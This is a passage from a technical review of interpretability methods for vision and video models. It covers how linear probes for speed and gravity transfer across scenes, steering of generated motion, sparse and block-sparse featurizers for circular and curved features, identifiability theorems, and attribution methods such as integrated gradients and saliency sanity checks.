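A probe for speed should keep working when other features of the scene change. Kneifl and colleagues changed one feature at a time, replacing the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a drinks can, the overhead camera with an oblique one, or two colliding balls with five. Applied unchanged, the probes on the objects did badly, with a median R² of 0.16 and negative scores in 26 of 57 tests, but their predictions still correlated with the true values at a median of 0.896. The two measures can differ this much because errors of scale and offset lower R² but not correlation. For example, if every prediction is too high by twice the standard deviation of the true values, the correlation is perfect but R² is −3.

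The researchers therefore kept the weights w and fitted only a scale a and an offset b, using ten videos from the new scene:

prediction = a (w · h) + b

Here h is the averaged activation. Wan's speed probe, fitted on balls, scored −2.27 on cans before this correction and 0.94 after it.

| Model | Median R², original scene | Median R², new scene, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.981 | 0.876 |
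| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.842 | 0.295 |

In Wan and CogVideoX, the direction in activation space largely carries over to the new scenes, but the conversion to metres per second doesn't. Open-Sora's probes do fairly well in the original scene but mostly fail elsewhere, which a test on more videos of the same scene would have missed. Probes on the average of all tokens still worked when a can replaced the ball (median 0.773), but failed under every other change.

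The probes transferred worst to the new camera angle. For speed, the recalibrated score fell to 0.54 in Wan and 0.47 in CogVideoX, although new probes fitted on the oblique view reached 0.91 and 0.92. A probe that measures speed in the image would be expected to show this drop, because from an oblique angle the ratio of image speed to physical speed varies with the ball's distance and direction, so no single scale can correct it. The change in the ball's appearance may also have contributed.

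### Turning a rolling ball around

In a steering test, Kneifl and colleagues checked whether changing a model's activations could make a ball roll right when it would otherwise roll left. They used a neutral prompt and 52 starting noises from which each model normally generates a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they rotated the activations at one layer about a quarter of the way towards the probe's "right" direction. A separate program then tracked the ball in the finished video.

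| Result (%) | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after a push to the right | 45 | 35 | 31 |
| Rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Rolls right after a push to the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Still rolls left after a push to the left | 77 | 50 | 33 |

The push to the right worked better than asking for that direction in words, and the opposite push never produced a ball rolling right. These results provide a kind of causal evidence that the probes on V-JEPA 2 lacked, because the outcome is the motion in a generated video. But the last row shows that the pushes are imprecise. After a push to the left in Open-Sora, the tracker could no longer assign a clear direction to two thirds of the balls, all of which had rolled left before. The study doesn't report a random push of equal strength, which would show how often damage alone reverses a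 ball's direction.

The vector that steers also differs from the ones that gave the high scores. It has separate weights for every token in the clip, so it may specify where a ball should appear in each frame more than a general direction of motion. When the researchers averaged it into a single vector and applied that everywhere, weak pushes had no effect and strong ones ruined the video before the ball turned. They did not get steering to work for speed, momentum or gravity. Probes with separate weights for every token need more than 200 videos to learn these quantities, and the pooled probes that do learn them don't steer.

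### The model's own estimate as a baseline

A network trained to remove noise should easily pass a comparison with its noisy input. If the transformer turns a noisy clip into a good estimate of the clean one, a probe will predict the ball's speed better from the transformer's activations than from the input. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge this for quantities that a probe can read from the clean compressed clip.

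Ghorbani proposes a stricter comparison, with the estimate of the finished sample that the model itself produces at the same step (x + σv in the notation above). This tests whether the activations hold something that the model isn't already showing. The estimate is computed from the activations and the noisy input, so it can't contain information about the outcome that those two lack. A linear probe can still do better on the activations, as it did for balance, so the fair measure is how much a layer adds to an equally flexible, equally well-tuned readout of the estimate:

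gain = R²(estimate and layer) − R²(estimate)

Ghorbani looked for hidden physical knowledge in movement generators, where the physics of every estimate is easy to compute from joint positions. A fifth of the way through denoising, adding a layer improved the prediction of balance and flight by at most 0.01. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal worth 0.005 in the layer and measured a gain of 0.013 for balance.

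The rate at which a jumping body falls was the exception. In the 50-step version of the movement generator MDM, adding a layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43. The gain shrank to 0.04 two fifths of the way through the steps and to below 0.02 at three fifths, as the model's estimate improved. In a second generator, MotionDiffuse, the gain was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeats.

None of the probing studies of video generators makes this comparison, so these results don't show that the video models' scores for gravity would shrink in the same way. To test this, one could decode the model's estimate of the video at each step, track the ball and fit a parabola to its path. If that gave gravity as accurately as the activations do, the probes would be recovering information already visible in the unfinished video. Kneifl and colleagues also took their activations from noised simulator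 clips, so it is unclear whether the probes would give the same results while a model generates its own video.

### Encoders or generators

Two studies from June 2026 compare how well video generators and encoders represent whether an event is physically possible, and they reach different conclusions. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports that generators do better. Punzo and colleagues find that one generator, LTX-Video, usually trails the encoders.

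Esmati and colleagues obtain activations by running the generator backwards from a real clip to noise in 100 steps, then fit linear probes on averaged tokens. On IntPhys and a similar benchmark called InfLevel, the smallest Wan model averaged 81.3 per cent correct, against 71.4 per cent for the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, and all three generators scored higher than all four encoders.

The ranking in Punzo and colleagues' results depends on the probe. The table compares LTX-Video with the best of five encoders. A scene in IntPhys2 counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. MVP scores videos in pairs, and its chance level for independent guesses is 25 per cent.

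| Benchmark and probe | Best encoder (%) | LTX-Video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys2, linear | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| IntPhys2, nonlinear | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| IntPhys2, attentive | 73.9 | 48.4 |
| MVP, linear | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| MVP, nonlinear | 87.7 | 68.6 |
| MVP, attentive | 95.0 | 83.0 |

With linear probes, the generator does as well as the encoders or slightly better. The 1.3-point gap on IntPhys2 amounts to less than one of the 51 test scenes. The encoders do better only when the probe can combine the activations in more complex ways. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of probe. Generators may represent this information in a form that is easier to read with a weighted sum, while encoders hold more information that a stronger probe can use.

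The generators' lead also depends on the benchmark. It vanished when Esmati and colleagues applied their method to IntPhys2, where every model scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent on single videos (chance is 50). Their main comparison averages accuracy over all layers, which lowers the score of an encoder that becomes accurate only in its later layers. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 stays near chance on IntPhys for about the first third of its depth. A model at 50 per cent for a third of its layers and 82 per cent for the rest would average 71 per cent, so comparing each model's best layer would be fairer.

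How researchers extract the activations may also affect a generator's score. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, Wan's accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent, although the model could still rebuild the video with a mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal depends on following the model's exact path between noise and video. The high scores for speed and gravity are evidence against this as a general rule, because they came from clips with added noise, which also takes the model off that path.

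They also tried to locate the layers that matter for generation by adding noise to one layer at a time and using their probes to judge how plausible the resulting video was. In Wan, adding noise to layers 3 to 5 had the largest effect, while plausibility was most readable at layer 22. This doesn't show that the early layers hold the physical information, because damage to an early layer spreads through all the later ones and can spoil much besides the physics.

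Linear probes can read a continuous quantity almost equally well from video generators and video encoders. Esmati and colleagues fitted probes for the starting velocity of a ball in simple two-dimensional animations. Two of the three generators reached an R² of at least 0.99, matching the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. The third, Wan, reached 0.88, although it was the best of the three at judging plausibility on IntPhys and InfLevel.

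## How a scalar quantity is laid out in activation space

If one quantity changes while the rest of the scene stays the same, the activation traces a path through activation space. A linear probe can get the same score on paths of very different shapes.

### Four layouts and what a probe reports

In the simplest layout, the activation moves along a straight line as the quantity changes. Suppose a layer has two units, and an object at a distance of y metres produces the activation y × (0.6, 0.8). At 1, 2 and 3 metres the activations are (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4). A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs the exact distance, even at 10 metres.

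An angle needs a closed path, usually a circle with activation (cos θ, sin θ). Two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover it exactly. A single probe fitted to the angle in degrees, from 0 to 360, reaches an R² of only 0.61 and predicts 180° when the true angle is 0°. If the data only contain angles between −90° and 90°, a single probe reaches 0.99, but it predicts 0° for a picture taken from behind, at 180°. A researcher who tests only the narrower range could therefore wrongly conclude that the angle has a single direction.

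In a third layout, each unit responds to a narrow range of values. For example, five units might prefer speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, with each response falling linearly from 1 at the preferred speed to 0 at a speed 1 metre per second away. A speed of 2.3 then produces (0, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). With weights of 1 to 5, the probe gives 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.3, and it is exact for any speed between 1 and 5. At 5.5 it gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. Even where the probe is exact, the distances between activations are not proportional to the differences in speed, since the activation for speed 1 is as far from the one for speed 2 as from the one for speed 5.

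The path can also bend through several dimensions without closing. Let the activation be (y, (y − 2)²), so that values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce (0, 4), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 4). A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers y exactly, both inside this range and beyond it. The second unit has zero covariance with y over these values, so the activation pattern is also (1, 0) and does not show the bend. Steering does reveal it, because moving the activation for y = 0 two steps along (1, 0) gives (2, 4), which no value of y produces.

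The table compares the probe's score with the largest share of the activations' variance that any single direction explains. The tuned units and the curve use only the five whole-number values.

| Layout | R² of a linear probe | Variance along the best single direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 100 |
| Circle, all angles | 0.61 (angle in degrees) | 50 |
| Tuned units | 1 | 25 |
| Open curve | 1 | 58 |

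Removing a direction and fitting a new linear probe doesn't reveal the number of dimensions either. Let p be the list of covariances between each unit and the quantity. Projecting p out of the activations leaves covariances of

p − p (p · p) / ‖p‖² = 0

so no linear probe can then predict the quantity, whatever the layout. For the tuned units, the five speeds still have five different activations after the removal, and a nonlinear probe could tell them apart. Even with a freshly fitted probe, then, Sanghavi's removal experiment could not have shown that depth lies along one direction. A better test is to average the activations at each value of the quantity and see how many dimensions the averages occupy, much as Ding did by predicting activations from the viewing angle.

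### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The best-known case of units that each cover part of a continuum comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues reported that a group of neurons in its early layers detects curves, each responding most strongly to a particular orientation. Together they coarsely cover the full 360 degrees. In 2024, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found detectors for orientations that no neuron covered, as Fel, Kowal and Byun recount in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

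The orientation of a curve is encoded in the pattern of activations across the whole group of neurons, and adding detectors for the orientations in between doesn't change this. A researcher who studied one of these neurons alone would correctly describe it as a detector for, say, curves that open upwards, but that description treats one range of a continuous quantity as a category.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a continuum

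A standard sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation for each input from a few directions in its dictionary, called atoms, with positive coefficients. This suits a quantity laid out on a straight line from zero, because one atom with a varying coefficient can represent every value.

A circle is harder to represent. Suppose a dictionary has eight atoms, 45° apart, and only the atom nearest to the angle can be active. The coefficient of the atom at 0° is 1 for an angle of 0° and still 0.92 just before 22.5°, where it drops to zero and the next atom takes over, so it behaves almost like a switch. The reconstruction error is at most 0.38. With 36 atoms, this maximum falls to 0.09, still with only one atom active. Training therefore favors dividing the circle into smaller and smaller arcs.

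Two atoms could span the plane of the circle if the coefficients could be negative and both atoms were allowed to be active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape and is active together wherever the input lies on it. The alternatives are shattering, where different atoms cover separate regions, and dilution, where many overlapping atoms are active and no small group suffices. In tests on 48 synthetic shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, capture was best when about four atoms could be active per input, while a lower limit led to shattering and a higher one to dilution.

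They found dilution in a real network, the language model Llama 3.1 8B. To reconstruct a shape, sparse autoencoders of five designs needed many more atoms than the shape had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. This evidence comes from text, but the same thing could happen to gloss in a vision model. A researcher might find one atom for matte surfaces, one for satin and one for mirrors, and conclude that the network sorts surfaces into three classes.

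Grouping atoms by how similar their directions are works poorly, because atoms that span one plane may be perpendicular and atoms for neighbouring stretches of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues got better groups by estimating how strongly each pair of atoms tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of all other atoms. They consider this a workaround, since atoms that respond to several unrelated things make the groups less distinct.

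### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer builds the grouping into the training. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single atoms with blocks, each a small set of directions. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where D_g holds the b directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coefficients, which may be negative. In two of the three versions, the method computes the length ‖z_g‖ of every block's list, keeps the k longest and sets the others to zero. The third shrinks all the lists and drops those that reach zero. A block with two directions can therefore hold a whole circle. Its coefficients are (cos θ, sin θ), whose length is 1 at every angle, so the block stays on as the angle changes. The length indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives its value.

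In synthetic data made by adding points from known shapes, a single block recovered its shape with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

Real activations have no known shapes to recover, so Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to describe activations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to a fixed accuracy. Using blocks instead of separate atoms saves bits, and much of the saving comes from specifying which ones are active. Choosing 2 of 100 blocks takes 12.3 bits, while choosing 6 of 300 separate atoms takes 39.8. But larger blocks have more coefficients to transmit. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. The main comparison allowed a reconstruction error of 20 per cent, which hardly affects image classification but is too coarse for depth, since a depth probe needed an error of about 10 per cent or less to keep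 95 per cent of its accuracy. The result also held at 10 per cent.

DINOv3's blocks could each use up to 16 dimensions but used only two to four on average. Fel and colleagues take this as the typical dimensionality of a visual concept. But a block can also use several dimensions because it merges unrelated features. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found up to three straight-line features sharing one block in synthetic data. The average is therefore weak evidence that single concepts have several dimensions.

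For the curves in InceptionV1, one block stayed active at every orientation. To see how it encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues showed the network synthetic curves at all angles and split the block's contribution into harmonics. Each harmonic occupies a plane: the first varies as cos θ and sin θ, the second as cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. The first three account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, whereas a plain circle would have only the first.

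The higher harmonics explain how narrow detectors can read from a smooth path. A weighted sum of the first harmonic alone gives a response of cos Δ, where Δ is the difference from the preferred orientation, and this reaches zero only at 90°. An equal mix of the first three,

(cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ) / 3

is also 1 at the preferred orientation but already 0 at 45°. The tiling neurons and the closed curve are thus two views of the same layout. The second harmonic repeats every 180°, which, according to Fel and colleagues, is why some families of curve detectors do too. The ring of direction-tuned units in V-JEPA 2 might have such harmonics as well, since Joseph and colleagues fitted only the first.

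A featurizer built from blocks can still split one feature across several of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed 64 straight lines and 64 curved shapes and gave the featurizer twice as many blocks as there were features. Its average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single atoms and 0.65 for the best method of grouping atoms afterwards. Some shapes were still divided between two blocks with nearly perpendicular directions, and the random starting weights affected which shapes were divided. A rule that lets overlapping blocks compete for a feature raised the share of well-recovered curved shapes from 0.77 to 0.90. In DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks for colour, position and orientation in rendered images. Most features were spread over several blocks, however, and they had to remove many blocks at once to see an effect.

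### What "linear representation" should mean

If a circle or a curve counts as a feature, it is unclear how much of the linear representation hypothesis still holds. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that the team's earlier definition had conflated two claims: that a feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He would keep the second, which a circle can satisfy. It requires that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate activations, and that a feature's vector scales with its intensity.

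If the length of a vector is the feature's intensity, as the scaling condition requires, different values of a scalar quantity have to differ in angle. Suppose a feature of strength r for an object at distance d produces r × (1, d). A clearly visible object at 2 metres gives (1, 2), and a faint one at 4 metres, with strength 0.5, gives (0.5, 2). The distance is the second number divided by the first, which no linear probe can compute. A probe would still do well on a data set in which every object is equally clear. Olah considers adding a third condition, that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity, but leaves it open. Even with that condition, a linear probe could recover only the feature's strength in this example, not the object's distance.

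Many examples of linear features don't show that everything a network does depends on them. A driving network might slow down near other cars because hundreds of small mechanisms respond to size, expansion or shadows, each in different circumstances, and each lowers the speed a little. No later layer would use an estimate of distance. A linear probe could still predict distance well by adding up these responses, even though the network itself never computed distance as a single number.

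Nor do linearly readable features have to add up to the activation, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. Let one unit encode gloss and another darkness, and let beetles, being glossy and dark, produce (0.8, 0.6). Later layers can read gloss (0.8), darkness (0.6) and "beetle" along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. All three readings are useful. But the sum of their contributions,

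0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2)

is twice the activation. A dictionary has to leave something out or halve the coefficients. If it keeps the beetle, gloss has no atom of its own for that picture, although the network may use it. One reply is that gloss and darkness are the real features here, because the network can't represent a beetle without them. That doesn't help with a later layer that looks up facts about beetles, since it still depends on the combined direction. The absence of a gloss atom is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't represent gloss.

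### Why scene variables might be linearly readable

Linear probes can find position and size in a classifier's activations, even though its training labels include neither. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves that this must be possible under certain assumptions.

In the theorem, the hidden variables of a scene form a unit vector z with d entries. Each class c has a central unit vector v_c, and its scenes cluster around v_c with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. There are enough classes, and their central vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. A function g turns each z into a different picture. The network consists of an encoder f and a linear classifier with weights w_c, and training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the standard loss for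 classification. Under these assumptions, f(g(z)) is a linear function of z.

The core of the argument is short if all classes are equally common. At the lowest loss, the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, so the log of the ratio between any two classes, c and a, must match:

β (w_c − w_a) · f(x) = κ (v_c − v_a) · z

Here β is a learned scale. Each pair of classes gives one such equation. With d pairs whose differences v_c − v_a are linearly independent, one can solve for z. Each entry of z is then a weighted sum of the entries of f(x), so a linear probe can recover z.

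The result depends on what the entries of z are. With d = 2, z is a point on a circle, so the cosine and sine of an angle are linearly readable, but the angle in degrees isn't. The theorem also covers only the layer just before the classifier, and only when the encoder has as many output dimensions as the scene has variables.

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map recovered z with an R² of 0.998 with five variables but 0.82 with twenty. With five variables and very tight clusters, R² fell to 0.66. Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to predict the category of objects in simple image sets, and fitted linear probes to predict other variables. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted values.

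| Variable | From pixels | From a trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Object size (Shapes 3D) | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Horizontal position (MPI 3D, real photographs) | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Camera elevation (Cars 3D) | 0.15 | 0.78 |

These networks had 512 output dimensions, far more than the number of scene variables, so they don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. The table also has no scores for networks with random weights. The researchers did test an untrained network on ImageNet photographs, and a probe on that network could already detect whether a picture was unusually bright or dark.

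### Why the impossibility result does not conflict

An earlier theorem seems to rule this out. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) study networks that learn from pictures alone and are meant to produce one number per scene variable, called a disentangled representation. They prove that for two or more independent variables z, there are infinitely many invertible functions h for which h(z) has the same distribution as z, even though each entry of h(z) depends on every entry of z.

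Suppose gloss s and lamp strength n are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

s′ = (s + n)/√2 and n′ = (s − n)/√2

are also independent, with the same distribution. One can describe every picture by s and n or by s′ and n′, and the pictures are the same either way. No amount of them can show which pair is the true one, so a method that separates one pair must mix the other.

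A linear probe can still recover s exactly despite this mixing, because s = (s′ + n′)/√2. Disentanglement requires a separate unit for each variable, while Reizinger and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that some weighted sum of units recovers it. For example, reading gloss well from Storrs and colleagues' code required a weighted sum of all ten numbers.

For other distributions, h can be nonlinear, and then a linear probe may fail too. Labels help rule out a nonlinear h. A classifier learns from them which pictures belong together, and Reizinger and colleagues assume that each class clusters around its centre in a particular way. A nonlinear scrambling of z would generally destroy this form. The theorem still leaves the rotation of z open, because rotating z preserves the form and only rotates the centres, so the labels can't rule it out. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of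 Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly concludes from the impossibility result that learning needs supervision or built-in assumptions about the models and data.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models without labels and found that the random seed and settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They could not reliably identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true variables.

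## Attributing a scalar output to pixels and internal units

Suppose a probe outputs 6 metres for a photograph of a parked car. A researcher can ask which pixels raised this number, which internal units raised it, or how sensitive it is to a named property, such as the car's gloss. The first answer is a map with one number per pixel, the second is a list with one number per unit, and the third is a single number. The sensitivity to gloss may be zero even if the pixels that show the highlights get a lot of credit, because those pixels also show the car's outline.

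F(x) is the output to be explained. It can be a class score, the value of one unit or the reading of a linear probe.

### Plain gradients

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when pixel i changes slightly. Krishna and Kamath teach a common method for turning gradients into a saliency map, which is to take the absolute value of each gradient and keep the largest value across the three colour channels at every pixel.

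A gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. If F is the mean of four pixels, each pixel has a gradient of 0.25, whether it is black or white. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives shares that add up to the mean, but this works only because F is linear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple counterexample:

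f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to the input, even though the output depends entirely on it. The same would happen to a bright highlight if a gloss readout levelled off above a certain brightness.

Occlusion covers part of the picture and measures the change in the output, so it doesn't need gradients. In Krishna and Kamath's example, covering part of an elephant lowers the probability of "elephant" from 0.95 to 0.75. But if either of two highlights is enough to make a vase look glossy, covering one at a time doesn't change the output. A picture with a grey square in it is also unlike the training pictures, so the network may respond to the square itself.

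### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference picture x′, called the baseline, and blends it gradually into the actual picture x. The credit for pixel i is the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual picture. In practice, a program averages the gradient over 20 to 300 steps. For the function f above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. The average is 0.5, so the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

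For the mean brightness of four pixels with values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the credits are as follows.

| Pixel value | Black baseline (0) | Grey baseline (0.5) | White baseline (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.075 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a black baseline, the brightest pixel gets the most credit, for making the picture brighter than black, while with a white baseline the darkest pixel gets the most, for making it darker than white. The picture and the function are the same in every column, and each set of credits is correct relative to its baseline. A map published without its baseline is therefore incomplete.

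Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and should score close to zero. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the choice of baseline an open research question, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) still describes black as the typical choice. Black is seldom neutral for a quantity that varies by degree, such as depth. If a depth probe reads 4 metres for a black image and 6 metres for the parked car, the pixel credits add up to only the 2-metre difference. Any pixel that matches the baseline also gets exactly zero credit, so a perfectly black car would get none with a black baseline, even if the network used the car's outline to judge its distance.

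Mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't settle which baseline to use, because the methods they consider all take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

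Reasonable methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. A method based on Shapley values switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages over both orders and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

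### Sharing credit across frames

The same formula works for a speed probe on video if xᵢ runs over the pixels of every frame. No single frame contains the speed, so the method has to divide the attribution among frames, and the baseline matters even more.

A clip has two frames, each a single row of pixels. A white ball one pixel wide moves from position 2 in the first frame to position 5 in the second. The linear readout for signed velocity subtracts the position-weighted total of the first frame from that of the second, giving 5 − 2 = 3 pixels per frame.

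| Baseline | Credit to first frame | Credit to second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Black clip | −2 | 5 |
| First frame shown twice | 0 | 3 |
| Second frame shown twice | 3 | 0 |

All three baselines have a speed of zero, so a zero score doesn't identify the right one. If the baseline shows the first frame twice, that frame is identical in the clip and the baseline, so it can't get credit.

Another problem with the black clip is that the credits depend on how the positions are numbered. If the ball's positions are renumbered to run from −3 to 0, the new readout still gives 3 for this clip and agrees with the old one on every clip of one such ball, but the first frame now gets a credit of 3 and the second gets 0. The two readouts differ only on clips where the total brightness changes between frames, which never happens with a single ball of constant size and brightness. The credits therefore depend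 partly on how a network would respond to clips it may never see.

The path is also artificial. Halfway between a still clip and a moving one, the second frame shows two half-bright balls, one fading out and the other fading in. A video encoder could respond very differently to this cross-fade than to slow motion. A path through clips of steadily faster balls would be more natural, and its credits would still add up to the change in the reading, because completeness holds for any smooth path. We would still have to choose which frame to hold fixed.

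### Do attribution maps depend on what the network learned?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that became standard. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it memorises them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

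Plain gradients passed the layer-randomization test, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized. In some cases, an edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

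With integrated gradients, the bird in a test photograph remained visible in the map after many layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their credit stayed similar. But when the ranking took sign into account, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost at once. The four-pixel example shows why. If we replace the weights of 0.25 with random ones, say −0.3, 0.2, −0.25 and 0.3, the credits with a black baseline become 0, 0.04, −0.2 and 0.3. One sign has flipped, but the order by size is unchanged because the pixel values dominate the product.

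*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these pictures.

Recent results are still mixed, though two newer approaches do well in their own papers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that rank correlations were low after randomisation for a transformer designed to show each patch's contribution, although ordinary correlations were higher. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows a map of a sea lion that loses first the animal's shape and then its edges, but this is a single example.

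Other maps keep much of their structure after the network's weights are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. After full randomisation of a ViT-B/16, the maps from one standard version had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals (ignoring sign), the highest of all the methods tested. The paper also found that the complete routes by which credit flows back through the network had changed about as much as they differ between two entirely random networks, so this change is lost when the method adds up the routes at each pixel.

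The result of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small vision transformer for medical images, the model's built-in map looked almost unchanged after randomisation, with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original. But the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after was 0.109, which is about chance. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

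*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that even a map that passes may be of little use. Cedro and Chlebus compared maps from 11 vision models with outlines drawn by people. Pretraining made the maps depend more on learned weights but didn't consistently improve their match with the outlines. For integrated gradients, 33 to 36 per cent of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the outlines of cats and dogs. A random ranking would have scored about 30 per cent, because the outlines cover that share of the picture on average. A poor match doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because the network may use the background. Conversely, in *Playing the Network Backward*, the settings that best matched object outlines on ViT-B/16 were worse than older methods at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the score.

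The randomisation test is also difficult to apply to a probe. If a researcher randomises the network but keeps the old probe weights, the probe's output no longer measures anything. If the researcher refits the probe, it may read brightness from the random network as well as it did from the original one. Both outputs are then the mean of the pixels, so the correct map is the same for both. The test would count an unchanged map as a failure, even though the map should not change. The test therefore makes sense only for quantities that a probe can't read equally well from a random network.

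### Credit to internal units

A linear probe's reading is easy to divide among units. Unit k contributes wₖ(aₖ − a′ₖ), where a′ is a baseline activation. With the earlier weights (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and activation (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), a baseline of zero gives contributions of 1.0, −0.2 and −0.2. If the baseline is an average activation of (2, 0, 0), the contributions are 0, −0.2 and −0.2. The first unit's contribution falls from the largest to zero because its activation equals the average.

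These contributions explain the probe's reading, not how the network encodes the property. In the vase example, the gloss probe subtracts the lamp unit a₂ from a₁. With a gloss of 1 and a lamp of 3, a₁ contributes 4 to the gloss reading and a₂ contributes −3, which is a large negative contribution from a unit that encodes only the lamp.

To attribute an output to units several layers earlier, one can apply integrated gradients to the units' activations instead of the pixels, or set a unit to zero and measure how the output changes. Zero is also a choice of baseline, and a strange one if the unit is never zero on real images.

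### Sensitivity to a named property

Concept activation vectors replace pixels and units with a property that a person has chosen. Krishna and Kamath explain the method with a classifier that recognises zebras. The researcher collects pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and fits a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. For each zebra picture, one then computes

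S(x) = ∇ₐF(x) · v

where ∇ₐF is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activation at that layer. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves along v. The final result, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

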